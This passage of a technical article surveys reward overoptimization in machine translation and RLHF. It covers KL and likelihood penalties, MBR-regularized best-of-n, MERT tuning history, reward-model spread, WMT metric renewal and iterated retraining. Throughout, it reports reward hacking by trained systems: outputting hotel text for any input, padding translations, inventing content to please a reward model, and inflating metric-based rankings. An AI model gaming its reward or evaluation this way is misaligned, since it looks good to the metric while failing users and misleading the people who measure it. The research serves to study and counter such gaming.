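Translation researchers have also kept systems close to their original behavior by continuing to train them on human translations. Yan and colleagues did this after training on BLEURT alone had produced the repeated hotel sentences. They combined the metric loss with the ordinary training loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the human translation:

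$$\text{loss} = \lambda \times \text{metric loss} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{likelihood loss}$$

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, English-to-German training no longer collapsed. Scores on the learned metrics rose, while BLEU and other metrics that aren't trained on human ratings stayed about the same. Yan and colleagues also looked at the run trained only on BLEURT, before it collapsed. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE had risen more than with the mixed loss, but BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. Compared with early stopping, then, the mixed loss gave smaller gains on the learned metrics but avoided the losses on the others. Without human ratings, it isn't clear which version translated better.

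A KL penalty is high when the model writes things that the starting model rarely wrote. The likelihood loss is instead high when the model gives a low probability to the human translation, as it does when it translates every source sentence as praise for a hotel. Because the likelihood loss pulls the model toward human translations rather than toward the starting model, it can also correct errors that the starting model already made. But it needs human translations, whereas a KL penalty needs only source text.

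In *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter language model to rewrite source texts so that a separate, fixed translation system can translate them better. The reward is the improvement in xCOMET over a translation of the original text. They add an explicit KL penalty to discourage reward hacking, such as nonsensical rewrites that exploit the metric.

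They tested the method with six translation systems on 16 language pairs. The table shows three of the systems. The GEMBA metric prompts a language model to find errors. Lower scores are better for both GEMBA and MetricX.

| | xCOMET | MetricX | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2 → 50.0 | 7.19 → 6.99 | 8.73 → 7.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.7 → 52.4 | 6.83 → 6.64 | 6.38 → 6.00 |
| TranslateGemma 27B | 57.5 → 57.9 | 5.11 → 5.04 | 5.97 → 5.69 |

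All three metrics improved for all six systems, but when the same 4-billion-parameter model rewrote the texts without this training, xCOMET scores fell for every system. GEMBA is the most independent evidence because it works differently from the learned metric used as the reward, although no human rated the translations.

These gains can't be credited to the KL penalty without a matching run that omits it. The setup has another safeguard, because training never changes the system that produces the translations. That system can mistranslate a bad rewrite, but it can't learn to write hotel reviews. LLaMAX3 had a KL penalty without this safeguard and still failed, so a penalty is weak evidence that a translation system is safe from overoptimization.

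Sampling is a way to use a metric without training the system or always choosing the top-scoring translation. QUEST, a method from 2024, draws translations from a distribution weighted by a metric, so higher-scoring ones appear more often. The optimum under a KL penalty is also a weighted distribution, so in both cases the output doesn't depend entirely on which candidate the metric ranks first. With very strong weighting, though, an overrated translation would still dominate, as in the lawn example at β = 0.02.

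### MBR decoding as a guard against reward hacking

Best-of-n can use a penalty too. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, took one from translation. They add each candidate's MBR score, its average similarity to the other samples, to its reward:

$$\text{choose the } y \text{ with the highest } \; r(y) + \beta \times \text{average similarity of } y \text{ to the samples}$$

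Suppose candidates A, B and C have average similarities of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.65, as in the earlier MBR example, and rewards of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.75. With β = 0, the method is ordinary best-of-n and chooses C. With β = 1, the totals are 1.45, 1.40 and 1.40, so it chooses A. With β = 5, similarity matters most, and the method chooses B, as MBR decoding would.

Jinnai and colleagues show that the MBR score measures Wasserstein distance from the starting model. Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If a policy always gives the answer *y*, all the probability in the samples has to move to *y*. The distance is then the average dissimilarity between *y* and the samples, so the answer with the highest MBR score has the smallest distance.

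This distance takes meaning into account, unlike KL divergence, which treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as different outputs even though they mean the same thing. For a policy that always gives one answer, the KL divergence is the negative log-probability of that answer under the starting model. Across 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors, this value ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats. A penalty that varies this much can easily overwhelm the differences in reward.

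Jinnai and colleagues tested how well the MBR score and the log-probability identify unusual answers. They represented the answers to each prompt as points in a ten-dimensional space based on meaning and measured each point's distance from the center. The MBR score had a correlation of −0.85 with this distance, so unusual answers tended to score lower, while the log-probability had a correlation of only 0.08. The MBR score also identified unusual German-to-English translations when COMET was the similarity measure, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.67.

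They then compared the selection methods on chatbot prompts, with up to 128 samples per prompt and three proxy reward models. The proxies' rank correlations with the gold reward model were only 0.32 to 0.40. In most settings, the combined method had a higher gold score than either best-of-n or MBR decoding alone, although its proxy score was lower than best-of-n's. Replacing the MBR score with a KL term gave only a marginal improvement over best-of-n.

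The combined method helped most when there were many samples and the proxy was poor. When the proxy was trained on 4,000 comparisons without added noise, the method was only about as good as best-of-n. The researchers also used the gold reward model to choose β. Ten prompts were enough to find a β that beat best-of-n, but someone without a trustworthy gold model couldn't choose β this way. The researchers didn't collect human ratings.

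In these experiments, the similarity measure was a general sentence-embedding model, separate from the reward model. This separation would matter in translation, where teams often use learned metrics for MBR decoding. If the same metric supplied the reward and the similarity, its errors could affect both. BLEURT, for example, rated the hotel text as similar to almost anything, so a BLEURT-based MBR score could treat it as typical instead of penalizing it. The method also can't screen out a mistake that appears in most of the samples, because such a mistake looks typical under any similarity measure.

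## Does a more accurate scorer make a better training target?

A scorer that agrees with people more often is not always a better training target. Translation researchers compared metrics, mostly lexical ones, as training targets several times between 2010 and 2016. Some metrics that ranked translation systems more accurately than BLEU did were no better than BLEU as training targets, and a few were worse. Results for reward models have since been similarly mixed.

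### Minimum error rate training

Before neural networks replaced them, statistical systems assembled translations from stored phrase pairs and scored each candidate with a weighted sum of features. Typical features were the probability that the phrases translate one another, the sentence's fluency according to a language model, and its length (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016, survey, *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*). Developers chose the weights on a separate set of around a thousand sentences, a step called tuning.

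*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced minimum error rate training (MERT), which chooses the translation system's weights that give the best metric score. The system first lists candidate translations for each sentence. MERT then varies one weight, *w*, and holds the others fixed, so the system's score for each candidate changes linearly. Suppose the system scores candidate A as 1 + 3*w* and candidate B as 2 + *w*. It outputs B when *w* is below 0.5 and A when *w* is above 0.5. The metric's value can change only at crossing points like this one, so MERT needs to check only one value of *w* between each pair of neighboring crossings. The system then translates the sentences again with the new weights and adds the new candidates to its lists, and MERT repeats the search.

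Any metric can fill this role, and Och assumed that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality".

### Tuning one system to many metrics

Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tested that assumption in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*. They used MERT to tune a Chinese-to-English system with 14 weights and an Arabic-to-English system with 16. They tuned each system to more than a dozen versions of the common metrics, including NIST, TER and METEOR. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives more credit for matching informative phrases. TER (translation edit rate) counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference translation. METEOR matches words with the reference and also accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word.

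The table shows how three of the Chinese-to-English systems scored on test data.

| Tuned to | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 |
| TER | 28.8 | 71.3 | 38.7 |
| METEOR | 30.0 | 84.7 | 44.7 |

Each system beat the others on the metric it was tuned to. The BLEU-tuned system came second on both other metrics, while the other two systems each did badly on a metric they weren't tuned to.

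Cer and colleagues then paid online workers to compare translations of 200 Chinese and 200 Arabic sentences. Earlier studies had found that TERp, a version of TER that recognizes synonyms and paraphrases, agreed with people better than BLEU did. Yet for the Chinese sentences, the workers preferred the BLEU-tuned system's translation to the TERp-tuned system's in 57.5% of cases. For the Arabic sentences, they preferred the BLEU-tuned system's translation to that of a system tuned with a version of METEOR fitted to human rankings in 62% of cases.

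These results are weaker than they look. Only three of the study's 25 comparisons between pairs of systems were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. For translations from Arabic, the workers had no real preference between the BLEU-tuned and TERp-tuned systems. Tuning to TERp was also erratic. Over five runs from different starting points, the BLEU scores of TERp-tuned systems had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for BLEU-tuned systems. The experiment shows that a metric's agreement with human judgments doesn't guarantee better translations after tuning, but it doesn't establish BLEU as the best target.

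The following year, WMT's organizers took up the question in an *Invitation-only Task* (2011). Metric developers each tuned the same Urdu-to-English system with their own metric, and people compared the results. *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011) reports the outcome. Three of the metrics were also tested that year for agreement with human rankings, so their accuracy can be compared with their usefulness as training targets. The correlations with those rankings are averages for translation from European languages into English.

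| Metric | Correlation with human ranking of systems | Tuned system won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESLA-F | 0.86 | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| ROSE | 0.70 | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| BLEU | 0.69 | 28% | 51% | 21% |

TESLA-F was far better than BLEU at ranking systems, but in direct comparisons people preferred the BLEU-tuned translation in 32% of cases and the TESLA-F-tuned one in 19%. ROSE was about as accurate as BLEU, yet tuning to it produced overlong, faulty translations that almost nobody preferred. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected a programming error, so the ROSE result may not show a metric being exploited.

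In the Urdu task, the raters called 47% of the comparisons between systems a tie, compared with 21% in the main European-language tasks. The Urdu translations were generally poor, and people may find it hard to choose between two bad ones.

WMT's 2016 tuning task used much larger systems, translating between Czech and English. In *Results of the WMT16 Tuning Shared Task*, Jawaid, Kamran and colleagues (2016) rated them with TrueSkill, which turns pairwise human choices into scores. Of the six Czech-to-English systems, the best and worst were both tuned to BLEU, the best with an algorithm called MIRA (0.114) and the worst with MERT (0). Systems tuned to the metrics MEANT and BEER scored 0.073 and 0.032. The choice of algorithm thus made at least as much difference as the choice of metric. Human judges found most of the systems hard to tell apart, and Jawaid and colleagues suggest that a few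 weights give too little control over a system built on so much data.

That lack of control also limits what this history can show about overoptimization. A system with 14 adjustable weights can only choose among sentences that its phrase pairs allow, so it can't learn to write about a hotel regardless of the input, as a neural system trained on BLEURT did.

### A bias toward longer translations

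METEOR provides the clearest view of how a metric can gain accuracy and become a worse target. It combines precision, the share of the translation's words that match the reference translation, with recall, the share of the reference translation's words that the system's translation matches. Leaving aside a penalty for word order, the score is

$$F = \frac{P \cdot R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}$$

A high α gives more weight to recall. Suppose the reference translation has 10 words. A 10-word translation that matches 7 of them has a precision and recall of 0.7, so it scores 0.70 for any α. A 16-word translation that matches 8 has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8. It scores lower than the 10-word translation when α is 0.5 (0.62) but higher when α is 0.85 (0.73), even though half of its words don't match the reference.

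Denkowski and Lavie (2011), in *Meteor 1.3*, fitted α and the metric's other settings to different kinds of human judgment. The ranking version reproduces people's rankings of translations, and the adequacy version their ratings of how much meaning a translation preserves. The H-TER version predicts how much editing people did to correct it. For the tuning version, they instead chose balanced settings by hand. They then tuned an Urdu-to-English system to each version three times and averaged the scores. These are the results on news text:

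| Tuned to | α | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | Older METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | – | 23.7 | 72.5 | 50.5 |
| METEOR, ranking | 0.85 | 19.3 | 94.6 | 49.8 |
| METEOR, adequacy | 0.75 | 22.9 | 77.3 | 51.4 |
| METEOR, tuning | 0.50 | 24.9 | 69.5 | 51.3 |
| METEOR, H-TER | 0.40 | 25.2 | 66.7 | 50.9 |

Tuning to the ranking version produced the worst system on BLEU and TER, and it did worse than BLEU tuning even on an older version of METEOR. Denkowski and Lavie conclude that versions fitted to human judgments make poor tuning targets, while the balanced version beats BLEU. But the H-TER version was also fitted to human data, and it beat BLEU tuning on all three metrics. The results track α more closely than they track the use of human data. BLEU rises at every step as α falls from 0.85 to 0.40, both on news and on a second test set of blog posts. The other settings changed too, so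 α may not be the whole cause.

A recall-heavy metric can still predict human rankings well if the systems in the test rarely pad their translations. Most developers had tuned those systems to BLEU, which limits padding because unmatched extra words lower precision. Omissions are then more informative than padding, so fitting the metric to human rankings raises α, the weight on recall. When MERT tunes a system to the resulting metric, BLEU no longer limits padding, and MERT can increase the score by making translations longer.

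However, no people judged these translations, and a paper from the same year gave reason to distrust the automatic scores. *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation* (Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng, 2011) tuned systems from French, Spanish and German into English using BLEU, TER and two versions of TESLA. TESLA matches phrases while allowing for synonyms, and it favors recall, like the ranking version of METEOR. Twelve judges compared translations of 200 sentences per language pair. For French, they preferred the system tuned to TESLA-M, the simpler version, in 52% of cases and the BLEU-tuned system in 29%. The figures were 51% and 31% for Spanish, and 37% and 28% for German.

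The TESLA-tuned systems produced about 26.5 words per sentence, compared with 22.4 for the BLEU-tuned systems and 22 for human translators. Although the BLEU-tuned output was closer to human length, Liu and colleagues read the translations and found that the BLEU- and TER-tuned systems often dropped small words and used short paraphrases. For example, one produced "interest on debt of the state" where the TESLA-tuned system produced "the interest on debt of the state". TESLA's bias toward recall offset this weakness.

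BLEU and TER scores would have led to the opposite conclusion. For translation from German, tuning to TESLA-M lowered BLEU from 49.6 to 45.6 and raised TER from 63.3 to 70.6, yet the judges preferred the result. Some of the damage in Denkowski and Lavie's table might therefore come from differences in length that people wouldn't mind. Such differences are unlikely to explain all of it, since the ranking version raised TER by 22 points, three times as much as tuning to TESLA-M did. The judges' preference was also uncertain for translation from German, because they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

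TESLA-F won from all three European languages but lost from Urdu, even though it tuned the same kind of system in both studies. A metric's value as a target therefore seems to depend on the languages and on the errors the system already makes. Balancing METEOR also helped only to a limited extent. When WMT's raters compared the balanced version with BLEU tuning in 2011, they preferred METEOR's translation in 11% of cases and BLEU's in 9%, and called the other 80% ties. In 2016, Neubig and Watanabe still listed the choice of metric for tuning as an open problem.

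### When neural systems trained on BLEU

Neural systems have millions of adjustable weights instead of a dozen, so a reward can change them much more. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes training a system first on human translations and then with a BLEU-like reward. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so Google's researchers used a substitute called GLEU, which is the smaller of precision and recall, calculated from matching sequences of one to four tokens. Adding length alone can't raise a translation's GLEU score, because it lowers precision. The researchers also continued training on human translations and stopped when BLEU on development data no longer improved.

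In English-to-French translation, this training raised BLEU on development data from 30.3 to 32.0 with the simplest decoding method. Part of that gain was possible without reinforcement learning, since adjusting the decoder to favor longer translations that cover the whole source raised the original system to 31.4. The trained system reached 32.2 with the same adjustment, so its advantage shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8.

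BLEU also rose on the test data, but human raters saw no matching improvement. This is a gap between the proxy (BLEU) and the gold standard (human ratings), but it does not show overoptimization. The BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice.

Models trained this way may not even be learning from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English system with a BLEU-based reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

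A constant reward can still change a system because each update raises the probability of whatever word the system has just sampled. The updates cancel out on average, but the system mostly samples words that are already likely, so most individual updates make those words even more likely. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect and suspect that it explains part of the gains in earlier work. Their simulations also suggested that the reward could correct very little, because training made the right word the most likely one only if it started in second place. When the real system's most likely word was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

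In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) reran the comparison both when the system trained with rewards on the same kind of text it had already learned from and when it had to adapt to a new kind. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Reward | Familiar text | New kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
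| Constant | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus the average of past rewards | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU, comparing five samples at a time | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On familiar text, none of the rewards made much difference, similar to what Choshen and colleagues had found. On new text, the BLEU reward helped considerably, and a constant reward had no effect. The last two rows use methods that can make poor translations less likely as well as good ones more likely. Without these methods, even a bad translation becomes somewhat more likely when the system samples it, because plain BLEU is never negative.

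The two studies disagree about whether a constant reward gives a small gain on familiar text, but Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results on new text show clearly that a system can learn from the reward. Those results don't show that people would prefer the translations, since BLEU was both the reward and the test measure. In older experiments that trained on a metric and gained less than a point, the metric may have contributed little to the gain. If so, a more accurate metric would not have helped.

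### More accurate reward models

Early evidence from RLHF suggested that more accurate scorers make better targets. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models predicted people's choices better than the lexical metric ROUGE, and were also better targets for best-of-n. Summary quality peaked sooner when selecting for ROUGE, and people liked the summaries at that peak much less than those at the reward models' peak. The larger proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments fit the same pattern.

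Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found an exception. They trained language models to answer questions, using reward models that scored relevance, factuality and completeness with varying accuracy. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models, ahead of the most accurate reward models. The experiments used a single question-answering dataset, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

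These results are compatible if accuracy matters most when one scorer is much more accurate than the other. The gap in accuracy is large between ROUGE and a reward model trained on human preferences, and between reward models with 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When scorers are similarly accurate, other properties can determine which one trains the better model, as they did for BLEU and TESLA-F.

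### Accurate scores with too little spread

One such property is how much the scores differ from one output to another. Accuracy on most reward-model benchmarks depends only on the order of the two scores in each pair, not on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores.

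A simple policy shows why. Suppose it has one adjustable number θ for each possible output, and that a higher θ makes the output more likely. The effect of θ on the average reward is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where π(*y*) is the output's probability and *r̄* is the average reward. If every reward is close to the average, every one of these values is close to zero. Squaring them and adding them up gives at most the variance of the reward, because π(*y*)² is never larger than π(*y*). The slope that training follows can therefore be no steeper than the reward's standard deviation.

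In this invented example, the policy gives three answers with equal probability.

| Answer | True quality | Accurate scorer | Less accurate scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

The accurate scorer orders all three pairs correctly, and the other scorer gets one wrong. But at the start of training, true quality rises 45 times as fast with the less accurate scorer, because it penalizes the bad answer much more heavily. With enough training, the accurate scorer would lead the policy to the good answer and the other would lead it to the fair one, so which scorer is better depends on when training stops.

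Developers can fix the problem in this example by multiplying the accurate scorer's rewards by 50, and some training methods rescale rewards automatically. Rescaling doesn't help when the policy hardly ever produces a better output. If one answer in a thousand is good and the rest are equally bad, a batch of eight samples will contain a good one only 0.8% of the time. In the other batches, even a perfect scorer gives all eight answers the same reward, leaving no differences to rescale. Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model's scores can vary widely on one policy's outputs and very little on another's, so no single reward model is best for training every policy.

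The translation experiments had related problems. Choshen and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to systems almost always sampling their first choice, which leaves few different translations for the reward to compare. TER owes some of its accuracy to penalizing reordered phrases less heavily than word error rate, a simpler metric. But Cer and colleagues found that tuning to word error rate worked just as well as tuning to TERp, and suggest that their statistical system couldn't reorder phrases well enough to benefit from the difference.

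Spread matters less for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. This may be one reason why, in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model's benchmark score was a good guide to how well it selected answers in best-of-n, but a poorer guide to how well it worked in PPO training. Policies did worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score.

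### Accuracy on which outputs?

Too little spread explains why a model improves slowly, but not why it gets worse. A model gets worse only if the scorer is wrong about the outputs that optimization produces, and a test on other outputs may not reveal the error. Denkowski and Lavie point out that researchers design evaluation metrics to score the finished output of systems mostly trained on BLEU. During tuning, a metric has to score whatever translations the search finds, including ones that no developer would have submitted to WMT.

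Stiennon and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy. ROUGE agreed with their labelers about 57% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries from models that had only imitated human ones. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while their reward model still agreed with the labelers 62% of the time. The better summaries differed in ways that ROUGE, which measures word overlap, couldn't detect.

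Even a test on good outputs can miss an exploitable bias if few of the outputs have the feature it favors. A reward model that favors long answers loses little accuracy when the answers in each pair are about the same length, just as METEOR lost little accuracy by favoring recall when few systems padded their translations. The experiments that tried translation metrics and language models on each other's benchmarks also used existing outputs, so they can't show which would be safer as a reward.

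*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of building benchmarks by how well they predicted overoptimization. It recommends comparing a wide range of good and bad answers from many models, and keeping the two answers in each pair as similar as possible apart from their correctness. But it also found that a benchmark that tracked overoptimization too closely could be worse at predicting performance on some tasks.

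Even a wider range of answers may not include the ones a policy will find. In the 2026 experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, agreement on ordinary answers barely predicted which judges would produce a policy that fooled the gold judge.

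## Does retraining or replacing the scorer help?

Retraining a scorer on the optimized model's outputs can fix errors that the model has learned to exploit, at least for a few rounds. The controlled evidence comes from experiments in which a model, rather than people, supplied the new labels. Translation researchers collect new human ratings every year, but so much else changes between years that the effect of the new ratings is hard to isolate.

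In RLHF, one developer can collect new preferences on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue optimizing. In translation, some researchers build metrics from ratings of many systems, and others decide which metrics to train their systems on.

### How WMT renews translation metrics

WMT started in 2006 and held its 20th edition in 2025. Its yearly cycle has four steps:

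1. The organizers collect new texts, and research teams submit translations of them.
2. People rate the translations of some or all of the systems.
3. Metric developers score the same translations, and the organizers rank the metrics by how well their scores match the ratings.
4. The organizers publish the ratings, which developers use to build the next metrics.

Garland and Berger used ratings from WMT23 and WMT25 to choose the prompt and language model for their WMT26 metric. They couldn't be sure that the old ratings would carry over, because WMT26 introduced contrastive ESA. So for the part of the task that separates error-free translations from faulty ones, they looked for a prompt whose accuracy changed little when they moved the cutoff score.

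This cycle has replaced BLEU with metrics trained on ratings, such as COMET and MetricX, and then added language model judges. Teams soon used the new metrics in their own systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 36 teams used MBR decoding and nine used quality estimation on their outputs. The organizers also published CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data so that teams could filter it.

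### When people rated the metrics' favorite

WMT25 had too many systems for people to rate them all, so the organizers first ranked them with AutoRank, which averages the scores of MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi-XL and two language model judges using the GEMBA prompt. The best system in each translation direction gets a 1, and higher numbers are worse. Professional annotators then rated about 18 systems per direction.

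Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 directions that people rated. The raters preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 directions. The table shows six directions in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had an AutoRank of 1.0. Human scores run from 0 to 100.

| From English to | Gemini's AutoRank | Gemini's human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score |
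|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.0 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Italian | 4.4 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Czech | 3.4 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| Japanese | 2.5 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Icelandic | 1.8 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 5.8 | 60.6 | 3.2 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training reward may explain the difference. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several translations of the same source, using XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA as the reward. AutoRank included a smaller XCOMET and GEMBA with different language models, so this looks like the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues described.

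Shy-hunyuan-MT still did well, ranking first in 10 directions among the constrained systems, which had to be open and have at most 20 billion parameters. Using metrics also doesn't always inflate a system's automatic rank. Algharb used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, and raters ranked it first for English to Chinese, while AutoRank ranked it fourth.

These comparisons are observational, since Shy-hunyuan-MT and Gemini differ in size, training data and much else besides the reward. A closer comparison is between Cohere's ordinary Command A model and CommandA-WMT, a version that had extra training on preferences and used MBR decoding and reasoning. People rated both in seven translation directions where AutoRank used its full set of metrics. CommandA-WMT had the better AutoRank score in all seven and the higher average human rating in five. Its human rating was slightly lower from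 Czech to German (85.6 against 86.8) and much lower from English to Egyptian Arabic (34.6 against 74.0). The changes usually helped, but the metrics did not detect the large failure in Egyptian Arabic.

The Arabic result may come from the choice of dialect. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task was Egyptian Arabic, and Swahili when it was Maasai. They point out that QE metrics would probably miss this, because these metrics usually don't receive the name of the target language. New ratings can't fix such an error unless the developers also add the requested language to the metric's input. A metric that receives only the source and the translation gives a good Standard Arabic translation the same score whether the user asked for Standard or Egyptian Arabic.

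### New judges at WMT26

By 2026, metrics that had replaced BLEU ranked below a lexical metric. WMT (2026) ranked metrics by agreement with new contrastive ESA ratings. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its latest translation models, reproduces some of the results, averaged over eight directions. The first column of figures shows how well each metric ordered whole systems, and the second shows how well its score differences on individual segments matched the raters'.

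| Metric | Type | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language model judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | Lexical | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| GEMBA with Llama 3.3 70B | Language model judge | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Learned | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Learned, QE | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The table shows that the old learned metrics needed replacing, but not why. They are several years old, so they were not trained on ratings of recent systems. Optimization may also have made them less reliable, since many teams now train on COMET-style metrics or decode with them, and few do so with chrF. The texts, languages and rating format had changed too. Unusually, the WMT26 reference translations came from machine output that people had edited or the organizers had selected, which could have helped chrF because it rewards similar wording.

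A newer judge can also fail once it becomes the reward. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's WMT26 system, which was trained by reinforcement learning with a language model judge as the reward. This step made the translations convey the source more fully, but it made a few low-resource languages worse, which the team attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. The average GEMBA score fell from 80.1 to 80.0 after this step, then rose to 81.8 after a short round of DPO on the problem languages and abilities. GEMBA is also a language model judge, so these scores can't show whether people would rate the translations the same way.

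Other teams changed how the scorer makes its choice. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that generates several translations and picks one by comparing them in a round-robin vote. The paper reports that this agreed with human judgments much better than the usual ways of reranking with a metric.

### Retraining on the current model's outputs

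The InstructGPT paper describes RLHF as a loop of this kind, but most of its comparisons came from models trained only to imitate human answers.

Comparisons of the current policy's outputs contain many more examples of the errors that optimization has made common. Suppose a model initially invents content in 1 of every 1,000 translations, and the scorer overrates those translations. A sample of 2,000 translations would contain about two examples, too few to teach the scorer much. If optimization raises the rate to 30%, a new sample of the same size would contain about 600.

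WMT's ratings dilute this effect. At WMT25, each direction had about 19 rated systems, with roughly 400 ratings each. If one system made the error in 30% of its translations and the others never made it, the error would appear in 1.6% of the ratings. AutoRank partly offsets this dilution, because the systems with the highest metric scores always go to human raters. Human raters will therefore probably catch exploitation of the current metrics, but they may never see a good system that the metrics underrate.

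In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the loop on Chinese-to-English video subtitles. They first trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. The reward model told the two apart 99.5% of the time. When they optimized Qwen against this fixed reward model, the reward kept rising, but the quality gap between Qwen and GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o, narrowed at first and then widened. Qwen had learned to add content that wasn't in the source.

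The team's solution, also called RIVAL, alternates between two steps:

1. Translate the source texts with the current version of Qwen, and train the reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to these new ones. Some of Qwen's older translations stay in the training data.
2. Hold the reward model fixed and train Qwen against it, with a limit on KL divergence.

The table shows the results. GPT-4o graded accuracy, and CometKiwi was a separate check.

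| | Accuracy | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.52 | 64.0 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-4o | 2.97 | 65.9 |
| RIVAL, round 1 | 2.69 | 65.2 |
| RIVAL, round 2 | 3.28 | 66.3 |
| RIVAL, round 3 | 3.06 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.99 | 66.8 |

Round 1 is close to ordinary RLHF, and it did worse than simple imitation. Round 2 used an updated reward model and did much better. The extra training could explain some of the improvement, but in the earlier experiment, more training against a fixed reward model eventually made the translations worse. The new reward model therefore probably explains much of the improvement.

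Accuracy fell again in round 3, as did the grades GPT-4o gave for completeness, coherence and style, while CometKiwi scores rose slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that preferences alone don't constrain the model enough when there are so many ways to translate a text. Another possible reason is that the reward model learns to recognize GPT-4o's translations. As Qwen improves, the remaining differences between its translations and GPT-4o's may reflect GPT-4o's style more than quality.

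For news translation, the team added a second output to the reward model to predict a translation's BLEU score. With preferences alone, BLEU for English-to-Chinese translation had fallen from 33.3 to 30.1 between rounds 1 and 3. With the BLEU prediction added, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and CometKiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. The CometKiwi gain is the better evidence because BLEU had become part of the reward.

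The improvements didn't extend to languages outside the training data. For English-to-German translation, the CometKiwi score dropped from 71.5 to 68.7 over the same three rounds. The updated reward model was trained on new Chinese and English translations but no German ones, so it couldn't correct this decline.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the same loop for chatbots in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using simulated preferences in AlpacaFarm. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, but each round improved the policy by less than the one before. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from later versions often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even though the reward models had improved.

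In both studies, as in the original overoptimization experiments, whatever supplied the labels also defined quality, or at least was used to measure it. Human labelers can miss the same errors in every round, and a scorer retrained on their labels then learns to miss them too.

### The cost and quality of new human ratings

Even careful raters miss errors. A translation researcher who reviewed WMT25's English-to-Serbian ratings found that raters had missed made-up words and marked correct passages as errors. Some raters also marked every word as wrong because the text was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, yet their scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90.

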